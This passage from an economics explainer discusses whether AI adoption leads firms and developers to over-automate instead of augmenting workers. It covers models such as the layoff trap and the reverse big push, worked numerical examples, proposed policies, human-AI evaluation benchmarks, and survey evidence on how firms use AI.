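In the example, the tipping point comes when half the firms have teams, because sales are then 250. If firms look only at current profits, a region just below that point ends up automating. If they look ahead, they also have to guess what other firms will do. Suppose switching is free, firms reconsider their choice every two years on average, and they discount future profits at 5% a year. Banerjee and Wang's formula then implies that a region where about 5% to 95% of firms have teams could end up with either teams or automation, depending on what firms expect.

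The trap arises only under fairly particular conditions, though. If outside clients spent more than 230 at each firm, keeping a team would be more profitable even if every other firm had automated. If they spent less than 210, automating would be more profitable even if no other firm had done so. The region can get stuck in the worse outcome only when spending falls between those figures. That range would be wider if workers spent more of their wages locally.

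#### Where the money goes

The problem can persist even if local people own the firms. They would receive the payroll savings from automation as profit, but AI fees go to a developer outside the region, and an automated firm pays a larger share of its sales in fees. Suppose residents own every firm and also spend 40% of their profits on local services, and outside clients spend 180. Sales are then about 265 per firm with teams and 237 without. Since 250 lies between them, both outcomes can still last. Banerjee and Wang show that local ownership can even widen the range of technologies for which both outcomes can last.

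In the layoff trap model, spending by owners helps reduce automation. If owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, the competitive automation rate would fall from 43.75% to 40%. The model doesn't track where AI fees go.

#### A transfer that ends by itself

Banerjee and Wang propose having firms that automate pay firms that keep their teams. Suppose 25 of the region's 100 firms still have teams. Sales are 245 per firm, so keeping a team leaves a firm 1 worse off than automating. But one more team would add 20 to local spending, and 65% of that, or 13, would stay in the region as wages and profits after AI fees. If each of the 75 automated firms pays 3.25 and each of the 25 others receives 9.75, the payments make keeping a team worth 13 more to a firm, which leaves it 12 better off than automating.

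The payments balance, so the transfer needs no government money. As firms rebuild their teams, fewer are left to pay, and once every firm has a team the payments stop. Firms then keep their teams, because a firm with a team earns 108 and would earn 106 by automating. The transfer may not be worth using if very few teams are left. Rebuilding a team means recruiting and training people, and Banerjee and Wang find that it can then be better to let the remaining teams go. They also acknowledge that the transfer may not be enough unless firms expect one another to rebuild.

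California and China already run transfers of this kind for electric cars. Carmakers there must earn credits by selling electric cars, and a company that falls short can buy credits from one with a surplus. Chinese carmakers paid one another 10.9 billion yuan for credits in 2021. Electric cars are easy to count, but a regulator would find it harder to decide whether a law office with six lawyers and a lot of software has kept its team. The automation tax has the same difficulty, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records would give a rough measure.

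### How better AI turns one model into the other

The two models imply different policies because firms have a stronger incentive to automate in one than in the other. In the layoff trap, automating more raises a firm's profit whatever other firms do, so the tax has to stay for as long as displaced workers lose income. In the reverse big push, firms want to keep their teams as long as other firms keep theirs, so temporary help is enough. Banerjee and Wang treat the layoff trap as a special case of their own model, in which local demand matters too little to change a firm's choice.

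Better AI can move a region from one situation to the other. In the example, AI fees took 40% of an automated firm's sales. If better AI let that firm charge more for the same fees, the percentage would fall:

| AI fees as a share of an automated firm's sales | What firms do | Profit if all keep teams | Profit if all automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Keep teams | 108 | 82 |
| 40% | Either, depending on the others | 108 | 94 |
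| 35% | Automate | 108 | 106 |
| 30% | Automate | 108 | 118 |

At 35%, the region is in the layoff trap. Each firm gains by automating, but all of them end up slightly worse off when they all do it, and the transfer would have to be permanent. At 30%, firms do better if they all automate, so only the harm to displaced workers could justify stopping them. With these numbers, both outcomes can last only while fees take between about 39% and 41% of sales. AI is improving quickly, so a region could pass through that range before a government had set up the transfer.

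### Do the assumptions hold?

#### Are a firm's workers its customers?

The layoff trap example assumes that people spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, which is far too high for most industries. If they spent 2%, *l* would be 1.4, the competitive rate 49.75% and the joint rate 49%, so firms would automate only slightly more than is good for them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. That is reasonable, but it means their result that monopoly protects against over-automation holds only if a single company sells more or less everything. A software monopolist sells very little to its own programmers, so when it dismisses them, it bears hardly any of the lost demand, most of which falls on restaurants, landlords and car dealers. In Banerjee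 and Wang's model, each firm is the only serious supplier of its service, and the trap still exists.

#### Do owners spend so little?

Across a whole economy, what owners do with the money they save matters a great deal. The layoff trap assumes at first that they spend none of it in the industry. But they may spend it elsewhere or invest it, which gives other people work.

Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a blog post that predates both papers, argues against a general shortage of demand. If AI produces more, it argues, somebody receives the income, falling prices make people's savings worth more, and the US central bank can put more money into the economy. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* criticizes a popular scenario in which AI sets off mass unemployment and a financial crisis by 2028, and says that such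 arguments fool smart people but almost no economists. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite that scenario as an example of public worry about falling demand.

Some evidence suggests that owners do spend. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, believes that rising share prices have supported American spending more than AI investment has, though he considers both supports fragile.

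These objections are stronger against the economy-wide version of the argument than against the local one. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and can't lower it just for a town whose accountants have lost their jobs. Shareholders in another state may spend their dividends, but not at that town's law offices. Banerjee and Wang include this local loss of demand in their model, which makes it the more convincing of the two models, though it covers less. For a whole country, the demand argument holds only if the central bank fails to act or something else hinders adjustment.

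Bayraktar's model of a whole economy with flexible prices suggests the same. Its pessimistic scenario doesn't depend on firms running short of customers, although an earlier version of the paper was called *The Demand Externality for Automation*.

#### Are lost sales a loss to society?

In the basic version of the layoff trap, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so weaker demand only lowers the price, and buyers save what firms lose in revenue. In the example, moving from the joint rate to the competitive rate costs firms 2.5 per position, but buyers pay 6.6 less for the same goods. Firms and buyers together therefore gain from the extra automation.

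Society still loses overall, because workers' income falls by another 13.1. In this case, though, the loss arises because displaced workers end up in jobs that pay much less, or in none, which is the problem that worker rents cause. The demand externality explains why firms may regret automating so much, but it gives much less reason to think that society as a whole is poorer.

#### What if displaced workers find new jobs quickly?

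Both traps weaken when displaced workers find new jobs. In the reverse big push example, if these workers replaced half of their lost pay, sales in the automated region would be 250 instead of 240, just enough for a team to pay for itself. If they replaced more than half, every firm would want its team back. The new pay has to support local spending, though, so it doesn't help if people have to move away for work.

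In the layoff trap, firms automate too little, rather than too much, if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs. If these workers earned 30% more than before, they would buy more, but each firm would ignore most of that gain because it would go to rivals. Firms would then automate about 53% of tasks, when 61% would be best for them as a group. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, citing evidence that displaced workers usually suffer large and lasting earnings losses.

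Falling wages also reduce the problem. If the wage fell from 100 to 80, the competitive rate in the layoff trap would be about 31% and the joint rate about 16%. The gap would shrink from 18.75 percentage points to 15, but only because workers would be poorer. Banerjee and Wang also find that flexible wages narrow the range in which both of their outcomes can last.

#### Trade and AI developers

A firm that sells mostly outside its region depends little on local wages for its sales. Its competitors may also be elsewhere, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that an automation tax in one country could push automation offshore. To prevent this, they suggest international coordination or a border charge like those used for carbon.

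Banerjee and Wang's ranking of the two outcomes leaves out the AI developer. In the example, the developer collects 52 from each firm with a team and 96 from each automated firm, so automation brings it 44 more per firm, while each firm loses 14. If the developer keeps more than about a third of its fees after paying to run the model, it gains more than the firms lose. A mayor would have no reason to count that gain, but the government of the developer's country might. It would also have to count what displaced workers lose.

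#### What about new products?

Firms in both models cannot use their savings to offer something new. A design studio that automated its routine drawings might start a service that clients couldn't afford before, and hire people to run it. Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation depends on such new goods. If they appeared quickly, displaced workers would find jobs sooner and local demand might never fall. Leaving them out therefore makes both traps look more likely than they would be in an economy that creates new goods quickly, but it is a fair approximation for the first few years after a wave of layoffs.

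### Has any of this happened?

Neither paper measures sales in a place or industry after AI layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the clearest sign of their trap would be mass layoffs together with falling profits, since cheaper production normally raises profits. They say displacement hasn't yet reached the necessary scale, and they describe their result as a vulnerability, not a crisis under way.

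Some firms have made large job cuts, such as the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that most companies would reach the same conclusion about AI within a year. But the studies of American unemployment and Danish pay have so far found little sign of such cuts. If most people in exposed jobs are still earning, they are probably still spending.

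Banerjee and Wang's model could be tested without waiting for a national slump. In the model, firms automate when their local market shrinks, even if AI hasn't improved. So if a large call center closed, nearby law offices and design studios should cut staff sooner than similar firms in towns where the call center stayed open. If firms behaved the same in both places, the link between one firm's payroll and another's staffing would probably be too weak to cause a trap.

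## Why would AI developers aim at replacing people?

Firms can only choose among the tools that AI developers build. Several economists think developers themselves lean toward automation, partly because it sells and partly because of a long-standing idea of what AI research is for.

### Two aims for computers

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could imitate a person so well that a questioner could not tell them apart. Brynjolfsson, who named the Turing Trap after this test, argues that matching human abilities has been the goal of thousands of researchers and engineers ever since. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay, and he called for a focused effort to build it. Some researchers called this goal "strong AI" and the building of machines that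 help people "weak AI". Given these names, Brynjolfsson is not surprised that strong AI attracted many of the best people.

The aim of augmenting people is almost as old as the aim of replacing them. In 1960 J.C.R. Licklider, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hoped people and computers would form a partnership that would "think as no human brain has ever thought". Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to make people better at solving complicated problems, and his laboratory later invented the mouse.

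Like Turing, OpenAI measures machines against people. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, also says he wants to build tools that augment people, so a developer can hold, or at least state, both aims.

Brynjolfsson gives practical reasons why researchers copy human skills. A professor has to find projects for graduate students that are new, useful and achievable, and a skill that people already have is clearly achievable. Philosophers also kept listing things computers would never do, such as playing chess or translating, and engineers enjoyed proving them wrong. He thinks these motives often lead researchers to work on problems that are harder and less valuable than giving people new abilities.

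Expecting AGI soon can also make assistants look like a bad investment. Suppose an assistant for mechanics costs $10 million to develop and would earn $3 million a year for five years. A developer that sees a 10% chance each year of human-level AI making it obsolete expects to earn about $11 million, so it builds the assistant. At 20% a year, it expects about $8 million and drops the project. Dropping it is a mistake only if the developer overestimates the odds. Acemoglu and colleagues thought AGI was distant when they wrote in February 2026, but AI has advanced quickly since, which makes the developers' view easier to defend.

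### What a developer can charge

In economics, "directed technological change" is the study of how incentives shape the kind of technology people invent. According to *Directed technological change* (2025), a history of the idea, it began in the early twentieth century, but economists largely ignored it until recently, when they applied it to problems such as climate change and AI.

One explanation is that developers prefer large markets, because software costs a lot to develop and very little to copy. American employers pay their 161,000 aircraft mechanics very roughly $12.7 billion a year (161,000 × $79,000), which is about the most they would pay each year for a tool that did all of the mechanics' work equally well. A tool that made each mechanic 15% faster would let employers do the same repairs with 13% fewer mechanics, so it would be worth at most about $1.7 billion a year. A tool that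 assists mechanics can be worth as much as one that replaces them only if it leads to work that nobody could do before, and a developer can't look up the size of that market in advance.

The replacement is much harder to build, and a large market doesn't show that anything is wrong. Developers build the wrong tools if buyers will pay more for a tool than it is worth to society. Worker rents and higher taxes on labor than on capital can both make a firm pay too much for a machine, while the risk of losing trained workers to competitors makes it pay too little for a tool that requires training. Developers can therefore lean toward automation simply by building what their customers want.

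Developers may also be able to keep more of the value of some tools than of others. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Acemoglu that differences in markups, or how far sellers can price above cost, can bias the direction of innovation. Suppose a replacement tool is worth $20 million to its buyers, and the developer collects $12 million of that. An assistant is worth $30 million, but competitors can copy it easily, so the developer collects $9 million. If both cost the same to develop, the developer builds the replacement. In theory, the bias could just as well favor assistants if they had the higher markups.

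### How an early lead can feed itself

Acemoglu and Restrepo argued in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that the market can neglect technologies that create work for people. In a short version for Project Syndicate, they argued that markets work badly when different kinds of technology compete, because the further ahead automation gets, the more profitable it is to invest in it.

This can happen if past research makes the next step cheaper. Suppose the first step in developing either kind of tool costs $10 million, and each step makes the next one of the same kind 20% cheaper. Automation is already two steps ahead, so its next step costs $6.4 million. A step in automation brings in $12 million and a step in assistants $15 million. If developers take one step a year, their profits in millions of dollars are:

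| Year | If they work only on automation | If they work only on assistants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Total | 38.5 | 41.4 |

Assistants earn more over five years, but a developer that looks only one year ahead picks automation. The next year, it can earn 6.9 from automation or 5.0 from assistants, so switching to assistants has become less attractive.

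A patient developer that kept all the benefits of its own research would start on assistants and accept a slightly worse first year. Automation's early lead therefore results in the wrong choice only if two conditions hold. First, the cost savings must also reach competitors, perhaps because researchers publish their methods or change jobs, so that every developer would rather let another take the first step. Second, assistants must be worth more in the long run. If a step in assistants brought in only $12 million, automation would be the better choice in the long run too.

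Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar lock-in through business models. The leading AI companies already know how to develop automation software and sell it to businesses. Start-ups build on those companies' platforms and often hope to be bought by one, so they develop what the large companies want. Workers may add to the problem by resisting tools that require them to learn new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that nobody has authoritative estimates of how far AI development favors automation, and that their own impression is anecdotal. The lock-in can't be complete, since Anthropic, one of the leading developers in 2026, did not exist when Acemoglu and Restrepo made their argument in 2019.

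### When the market's direction is efficient but bad for workers

Developers could choose the direction that produces the most and still leave workers poorer than they need to be. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) starts from a model in which competitive firms choose the technology that maximizes output. Firms don't underinvest in augmentation in this version, because no other technology would create more total value. But the government in the model can't move money from owners to workers, so it can change who gets what only by changing the technology.

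In their example of automation, buyers spend the same amount on every task, and output depends on the share of tasks that machines do, *A*:

output = (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*)

*K* and *L* are the amounts of capital and labor. If *K* is 0.4 and *L* is 0.6, output is highest when machines do 40% of the tasks, and that is what the market chooses. Workers receive a share of output equal to the share of tasks they do. With the market's output set to 100:

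| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the market's choice) | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 97.9 | 68.5 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 91.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |

Holding automation at 30% lowers output by about 2% and raises workers' income by 14%. Even a government that cared only about workers would want machines to do about 17% of the tasks, because below that level workers would lose more from the fall in output than they would gain from their larger share of it.

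A government that could transfer money without waste would do better not to steer the technology. It could let firms automate 40% of tasks and transfer 10 from owners to workers. Workers would then have 70 and owners 30, and both would be better off than with 30% automation. Steering makes sense only when transfers waste money, for example because taxes discourage people from working or investing. With these numbers, holding automation at 30% is better than a transfer if more than about 20% of the transferred money is lost.

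In the 2026 version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology brings larger benefits where safety nets are less efficient. As technology lowers the value of labor, the benefits of steering first grow and then shrink, and past a certain point the government should rely more on redistribution.

The model doesn't always support building assistants. If machines and labor are fairly hard to substitute for each other, as most economists think, technology that makes labor more productive lowers wages relative to the return on capital, much as the wire stripper could lower electricians' pay. A government that wanted higher wages would then favor better machines. Korinek and Stiglitz still give intelligent assistants as an example of technology that is good for workers, but this is true only if demand for the work grows enough.

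In another part of the paper, specialized workers have bargaining power, and firms do sacrifice output. Suppose a worker using a specialized process produces $110 a day but is so hard to replace that she can demand $95. A standardized process produces $100, and plenty of people would do the job for $80. The firm keeps $15 with the specialized process and $20 with the standardized one, so it prefers the standardized one, although the economy loses $10 a day. Worker rents are again the problem, but here they affect which processes people invent. Workers with bargaining power may also hold back labor to keep their pay high, so the case for more specialization isn't clear-cut. In the model, the government prefers the specialized process only if it gives enough weight to workers' welfare.

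### Scoring AI alone or with a person

To tell whether a model has improved, developers usually test it alone and compare it with people working alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests steer research toward replacing people, because researchers improve whatever the tests measure. Brynjolfsson had already called for benchmarks that reward AI for helping people do what they couldn't do on their own.

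Testing AI models with a person instead of alone can change which one looks best. Suppose one model gives the right answer 90% of the time, but its mistakes look as confident as its correct answers, so a person catches only a tenth of them. Together they are right 91% of the time. Another model is right only 85% of the time but signals when it is unsure, so the person catches half of its mistakes and together they are right 92.5% of the time. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and others, which found that making an AI as accurate as possible by itself can lower the team's results, because people find it harder to predict when a very complex model will fail.

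Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure more than whether the team gets the right answer:

| What to measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| The team's results | Accuracy, time and money spent, consistency, new solutions |
| The effect on the person | What she learns, mental effort, whether she relies on the AI when she should, sense of control |
| How well they work together | Time spent communicating, shared understanding, recovery from mistakes |

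The suggested starting point is software engineering. Programmers would fix real problems reported in open-source projects, and researchers would compare people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. The researchers would record how many problems each group fixed, how long it took, whether reviewers accepted the code, and how often people were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. Participants would also solve problems without AI before and after the experiment, to show whether working with it had improved or weakened their skills.

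Such tests are slow and expensive. If people fixed 60% of the problems with one model and 65% with another, researchers would need roughly 1,500 attempts per model to detect the difference reliably. At an hour per attempt and $80 an hour, that costs $120,000 per model, while software can grade a test of AI alone for very little. People also differ in skill, including skill at using AI, which makes results hard to reproduce. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore use tests of AI alone for screening, simulated people for quick experiments, and real people mainly before a release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably don't get tired or make biased judgments the way real ones do.

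A team score also rewards complementarity only if researchers compare it with the score of AI alone. If the AI alone fixed 70% of the problems and the team fixed 71%, the person added almost nothing. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that this would be common, and that a fair test would sometimes favor removing the person. Workers also don't necessarily gain from a high team score, since a tool that makes everyone faster can still lower their pay. The argument that a new test would change what companies sell is indirect too, because it rests mostly on how benchmarks have steered AI research so far.

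### One model, many uses

Companies that sell AI have commercial reasons to make it helpful to people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are major products, and many of their users want help with work they still do themselves. The same company can also develop both technology that helps workers and technology that could replace them. In slides from 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz contrast Google Maps, which helped newcomers find work as drivers, with self-driving cars from Google's sister company Waymo, which threaten that work.

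Users also decide how to use a general-purpose model. People handed Claude whole tasks more often in August 2025 than at the start of that year. Anthropic suggests this may be because the models became more capable or because people learned to delegate. In the second case, workers who adapt well could see higher demand and better pay.

Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026) model this kind of choice in *The Directions of Technical Change*. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and using AI takes some of it because she has to supervise. She adopts a tool if it produces what is scarce in her job, even if that isn't what she spends most of her time on. Suppose an hour of a lawyer's usual mix of work is worth $100, and an extra page of research is worth $20. She could write two pages of research in an hour, and an AI tool could produce three for each hour she supervises it. The tool is better at research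 than she is, but she doesn't adopt it because three pages are worth only $60. She starts using it once it produces more than five pages an hour. Between that point and a higher threshold, she uses the tool for part of her time and keeps doing some of the work herself.

This model assumes that the worker maximizes output and that nothing in the labor market or the firm gets in her way, so she doesn't choose the wrong tools. It also takes the tools as given. Koren and colleagues note that developers may respond to market incentives, but they do not model that response. A developer has good reason to supply the tools workers lack if workers choose them, but the incentives to cut labor costs return if managers choose.

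Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different vision of how to use existing technology, not a fundamentally distinct technology. In the aircraft example, the Automator and the Assistant both need a model that can diagnose a faulty engine. Developers then choose between automation and augmentation mainly in the product they build around the model, such as whether it asks the mechanic questions or tells her which screw to turn.

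This weakens the argument about early leads, which assumed that research on automation makes only automation cheaper. If each step made both kinds of tool cheaper, the next step in assistants would also cost $6.4 million. Developers would then choose assistants immediately, because assistants would earn $8.6 million in the first year and automation $5.6 million. In practice, progress on one kind of tool probably carries over only partly to the other. Better reasoning helps both, but a model that has only learned to finish tasks alone may be bad at asking questions or explaining itself. Progress on assistants can also help automation, as in customer support.

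### Can governments steer developers?

If automation's lead is the problem, a small early subsidy could be enough to correct it. In the example with separate lines of research, a payment of just over $0.6 million in the first year would make assistants the better choice, and the next year they would earn more than automation without help. If the government waited until the fifth year of work on automation, it would have to pay about $7.5 million over three years. But officials would need to know that assistants were the better line in the long run.

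Research grants are the most direct way to encourage augmentation. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest funding research on how to design AI that improves people's decisions and learning. This is a sensible target because competitors can copy good designs, so no single company has much reason to pay for them. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, which they consider enough to make a difference. But industry spends far more, and hired almost 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest prizes for teams competing to meet a goal, but they doubt that American politics would tolerate many publicly funded failures.

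Governments have more influence as customers. Public insurance programs paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Officials could buy AI that supports teachers, or set payment rates for care that nurse practitioners give with the help of AI. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to spread electronic health records, and the share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. That shows governments can spread a technology quickly, but it isn't evidence that they can pick the kind that benefits workers.

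Stricter competition policy might free start-ups from designing products to suit the large companies that could acquire them. It wouldn't necessarily lead to more tools that assist workers, because if customers want automation, competing developers will supply it as readily as a single developer would.

Acemoglu and colleagues also want to strengthen people's ownership of their expertise. They compare AI companies' use of writers' and artists' work with the music piracy of the Napster era, when technology changed faster than the law and creators bore the cost. Having to pay for such work would raise the cost of building software that imitates people, but also of building some assistants, including the one that learned from the best customer-support agents' chats.

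Korinek's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, adds some gentler measures. He would give developers better guidance on how design choices affect workers, require applicants for public research funding to assess the effects on different kinds of workers, and give employees a say in which technology their company adopts.

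*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favors free markets, objects that nobody can make such assessments reliably. Cash machines seemed likely to replace bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets created careers in financial analysis, and satellite navigation helped to create ride-hailing and delivery apps. It argues that officials who design technology around today's jobs could prevent new ones from appearing, and that businesses have better access to the information needed to judge. AEI wants governments to stick to education, training, competition and safety nets, and it expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually.

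The examples are good evidence that forecasts about jobs often fail, but weaker evidence that the market finds the best direction, because they don't show what developers would have built under other incentives. The task model also shows that higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher wages. The objection is strongest against Korinek's assessments and against taxes or subsidies for particular technologies, which require officials to predict whose pay an invention will raise. It is weaker against a school system that buys a tool for its teachers, because the school system only has to judge whether the tool helps them teach.

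Brynjolfsson shares much of this doubt. He thinks officials are unlikely to be able to define in advance which technologies augment people, since most both augment and automate, and the result depends on how firms use them. He therefore prefers broad incentives, such as lower taxes on wages. As with a carbon tax, the government changes a price and lets companies decide how to respond. Lower taxes on wages would make tools that keep people in their jobs more attractive to buyers. They would do less to encourage developers to produce knowledge that competitors can copy, because each developer would still rather let another pay to produce it first.

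## Do firms in fact invest too little in augmentation?

Automation taxes, research grants and lower taxes on wages make sense as remedies only if firms lean too far toward automation. The proposed causes of such a bias are plausible, but each could be too weak to matter, or an opposing force could cancel it out. Testing whether the bias exists requires evidence on what firms spend on automation and augmentation, and on how much society as a whole benefits from that spending.

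### What a direct test would need

A sensible firm moves money toward whichever use pays it more, until the last dollar earns it the same return in every use. A direct test for underinvestment would therefore need data on how much firms spend on automation and on augmentation, and on the private and social returns to the last dollar spent on each. The figures below are invented, and they assume that a dollar spent elsewhere in the economy would return $1.10 to society as a whole.

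| | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| Firm's return on the last dollar | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Everyone's return on the last dollar, case A | $0.95 | $1.30 |
| Everyone's return on the last dollar, case B | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| Everyone's return on the last dollar, case C | $1.40 | $1.20 |

Firms behave the same way in all three cases because they consider only their own return. In case A they underinvest in augmentation, and moving one dollar from automation to augmentation would leave society 35 cents better off. In case B their split is efficient, even though 60% of the money goes to automation. In case C they spend too little on both, and the shortfall in automation causes the larger loss. Spending figures alone can therefore show that firms favor automation, but not that this is inefficient.

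Whether firms invest too little depends on the return on the last dollar they spend, which is usually lower than the return on the first. The assistant that helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues was probably a good purchase, but that average doesn't show what the company would gain from spending another million dollars on it.

Nobody has the data for even the first row of the table. Most of the visible spending goes into data centers. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reached $412 billion in 2025, but a data center can run the Automator and the Assistant on the same chips. Firm surveys come a little closer. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) uses a survey in which the German research institute ZEW asks companies separately about generative AI and about automated workflows such as invoice processing.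 Companies answer only yes or no, though, so a firm with one chatbot gives the same answer as a firm with a thousand.

Estimates of how widely firms use AI vary greatly. The Federal Reserve (2026) set out two from late 2025, one that 18% of firms used AI and another that 78% of workers had employers that used it. Counting workers instead of firms explains some of the difference, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. But when Bonney, Breaux and colleagues weighted the lower survey by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study for the US Census Bureau, they got only 32%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from what the surveys ask and whom they reach.

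Measuring the social return is harder still. Researchers would have to follow displaced workers into their next jobs and trained workers to their next employers, and trace savings through to customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo came closest, estimating that lost worker rents offset most of the gains from American automation between 1980 and 2016, but they had no comparable estimate for augmentation.

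#### An argument from absence

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on an informal assessment. They argue that tools that help workers should also help firms, which would get more output from the same inputs and might have new products to sell. Firms should therefore be eager to buy these tools. As far as the three economists can tell, firms are not, so they conclude that something must be stopping firms from buying them.

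They do consider explanations other than market failure. The tools may not work well enough, or may earn less than the alternatives. Developers may also be slow to offer them, in which case the market should catch up by itself. They doubt that these explanations fully account for the problem, but they can't rule it out with their evidence, because either a market failure or a disappointing tool could explain why nobody buys it.

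One of Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples could support either view. Food couriers in China often have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing struggled with this, completed fewer orders and received worse reviews. In 2024 developers at one private delivery company noticed the problem and added a chatbot that turns speech into text and text into speech during the call. Chen and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the gap in reviews closed, and that these couriers then did better than the others. Voice assistants had been on phones since 2011, so perhaps firms could have built this cheap and useful tool years earlier. Or perhaps speech recognition only recently became good enough for a noisy street.

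### What does the market fail to price?

Gans wants economists to establish whether firms underinvest in augmentation before they recommend policies. He grants that Acemoglu and colleagues spend some time on the question, but he can't see how the nine policies they propose follow from their analysis. He calls the policies a "laundry list" of things they would like to see anyway. The list includes building AI expertise in government, giving workers a voice and loosening occupational licensing. He suspects that licensed doctors would not consider looser licensing pro-worker.

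The complaint is only partly fair. The gap between taxes on labor and software directly justifies equalizing them. Worker rents are also a mispricing of the kind Gans asks for, because the firm compares the cost of the machine with a wage that is higher than what the worker could produce elsewhere. Research grants also make sense for designs that competitors can copy. But AI expertise in government helps carry out policy and does not correct a price. Looser licensing would shrink some rents and so weaken one motive to automate, but Acemoglu and colleagues recommend it so that less expert workers can use AI to take on more.

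A harder problem for their case is that the best-documented price gaps explain why firms might replace too many people, but not why they might invest too little in augmentation. If a tax reform stopped an airline from buying the Automator, the airline might keep its mechanics and buy nothing. Showing that firms neglect the Assistant requires identifying benefits that the airline can't collect, such as skills that mechanics take to a competitor. Economists have good theory on these benefits but little measurement of them for AI.

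Gans asks for a reason to expect a bias, but finding one would not settle the matter, because it would show only the direction of the bias, not its size. Rents and taxes could both push firms toward automation by too little to justify the cost of a policy.

### What workers want and what start-ups build

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford study by Yijia Shao and colleagues, provides evidence on what developers build. The researchers asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations, taken from the government's occupational database. Workers rated how much they wanted an AI agent to take over tasks from their own jobs, after considering whether they enjoyed the work and whether the job might disappear. AI experts separately rated whether an agent could do each task. Workers favored handing over 46.1% of the tasks, mostly to free time for more valuable work.

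The two ratings together divide the tasks into four zones:

| | AI can do the task | AI can't do it well yet |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want AI to do it | "Green light" | Opportunity for research |
| Workers don't want AI to do it | "Red light" | Low priority |

Shao and colleagues then matched the tasks to start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a prominent Silicon Valley investor. About 41% of the matches were with tasks that workers did not want to give up. The researchers describe this as a mismatch between investment and workers' wishes.

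The 41% figure shows a smaller mismatch between start-ups and workers than it seems to. If workers favor automating 46.1% of tasks, start-ups that picked tasks at random would choose ones workers don't want automated about 54% of the time, assuming that both calculations use the same cutoff between wanted and unwanted tasks. The start-ups chose such tasks 41% of the time, so they did better than chance at choosing tasks that workers wanted to hand over.

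The matches also give little evidence of whether a start-up is automating a task or helping a worker do it. A start-up working on legal research may sell software that does the research or software that helps a lawyer do it, and both would match the same task. The matches also aren't weighted by funding, so a company with two founders counts as much as one that has raised $100 million.

Workers' wishes are also a poor measure of what benefits everyone. A translator may want to keep routine documents because they pay her rent, while her customers would gain from a cheaper service. She may also be glad to hand over a tedious task without realizing that it was the reason her employer needed a full-time translator. The study is better evidence about what kinds of tools people would accept. Its scale of human involvement runs from none to essential, and in 47 of the 104 occupations workers most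 often preferred the middle level, an equal partnership with the AI. That suggests plenty of demand for augmentation among users, though their employers may not be willing to pay for it. The study gives no evidence that start-ups ignore this demand.

### What employers report

Companies say they use AI mostly to help their staff. The Census Bureau's supplementary survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function, and firms expected this to reach 22% within six months. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms, presumably only those that had adopted AI, used it to augment workers' tasks, and that 2% had reduced employment.

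Firms using AI replace single tasks more often than they cut jobs. In an earlier Census survey, Bonney and colleagues found that about 27% of firms using AI had replaced some worker tasks with it, and 5% had seen any change in employment. Those firms expected the figures to rise soon to nearly 35% and 12%. In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a 2026 talk that draws on both surveys, Ron Jarmin still put the share replacing tasks at about one in four, so firms seem to have replaced less work than they predicted.

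These answers seem to show that firms don't lean toward automation, but a count of firms can be badly misleading when a few firms employ most people. Among 1,000 firms with the size distribution above, nine employ about 56% of all workers. If those nine used AI only to replace workers and the other 991 used it only to help workers, the survey would show replacement at fewer than 1% of firms.

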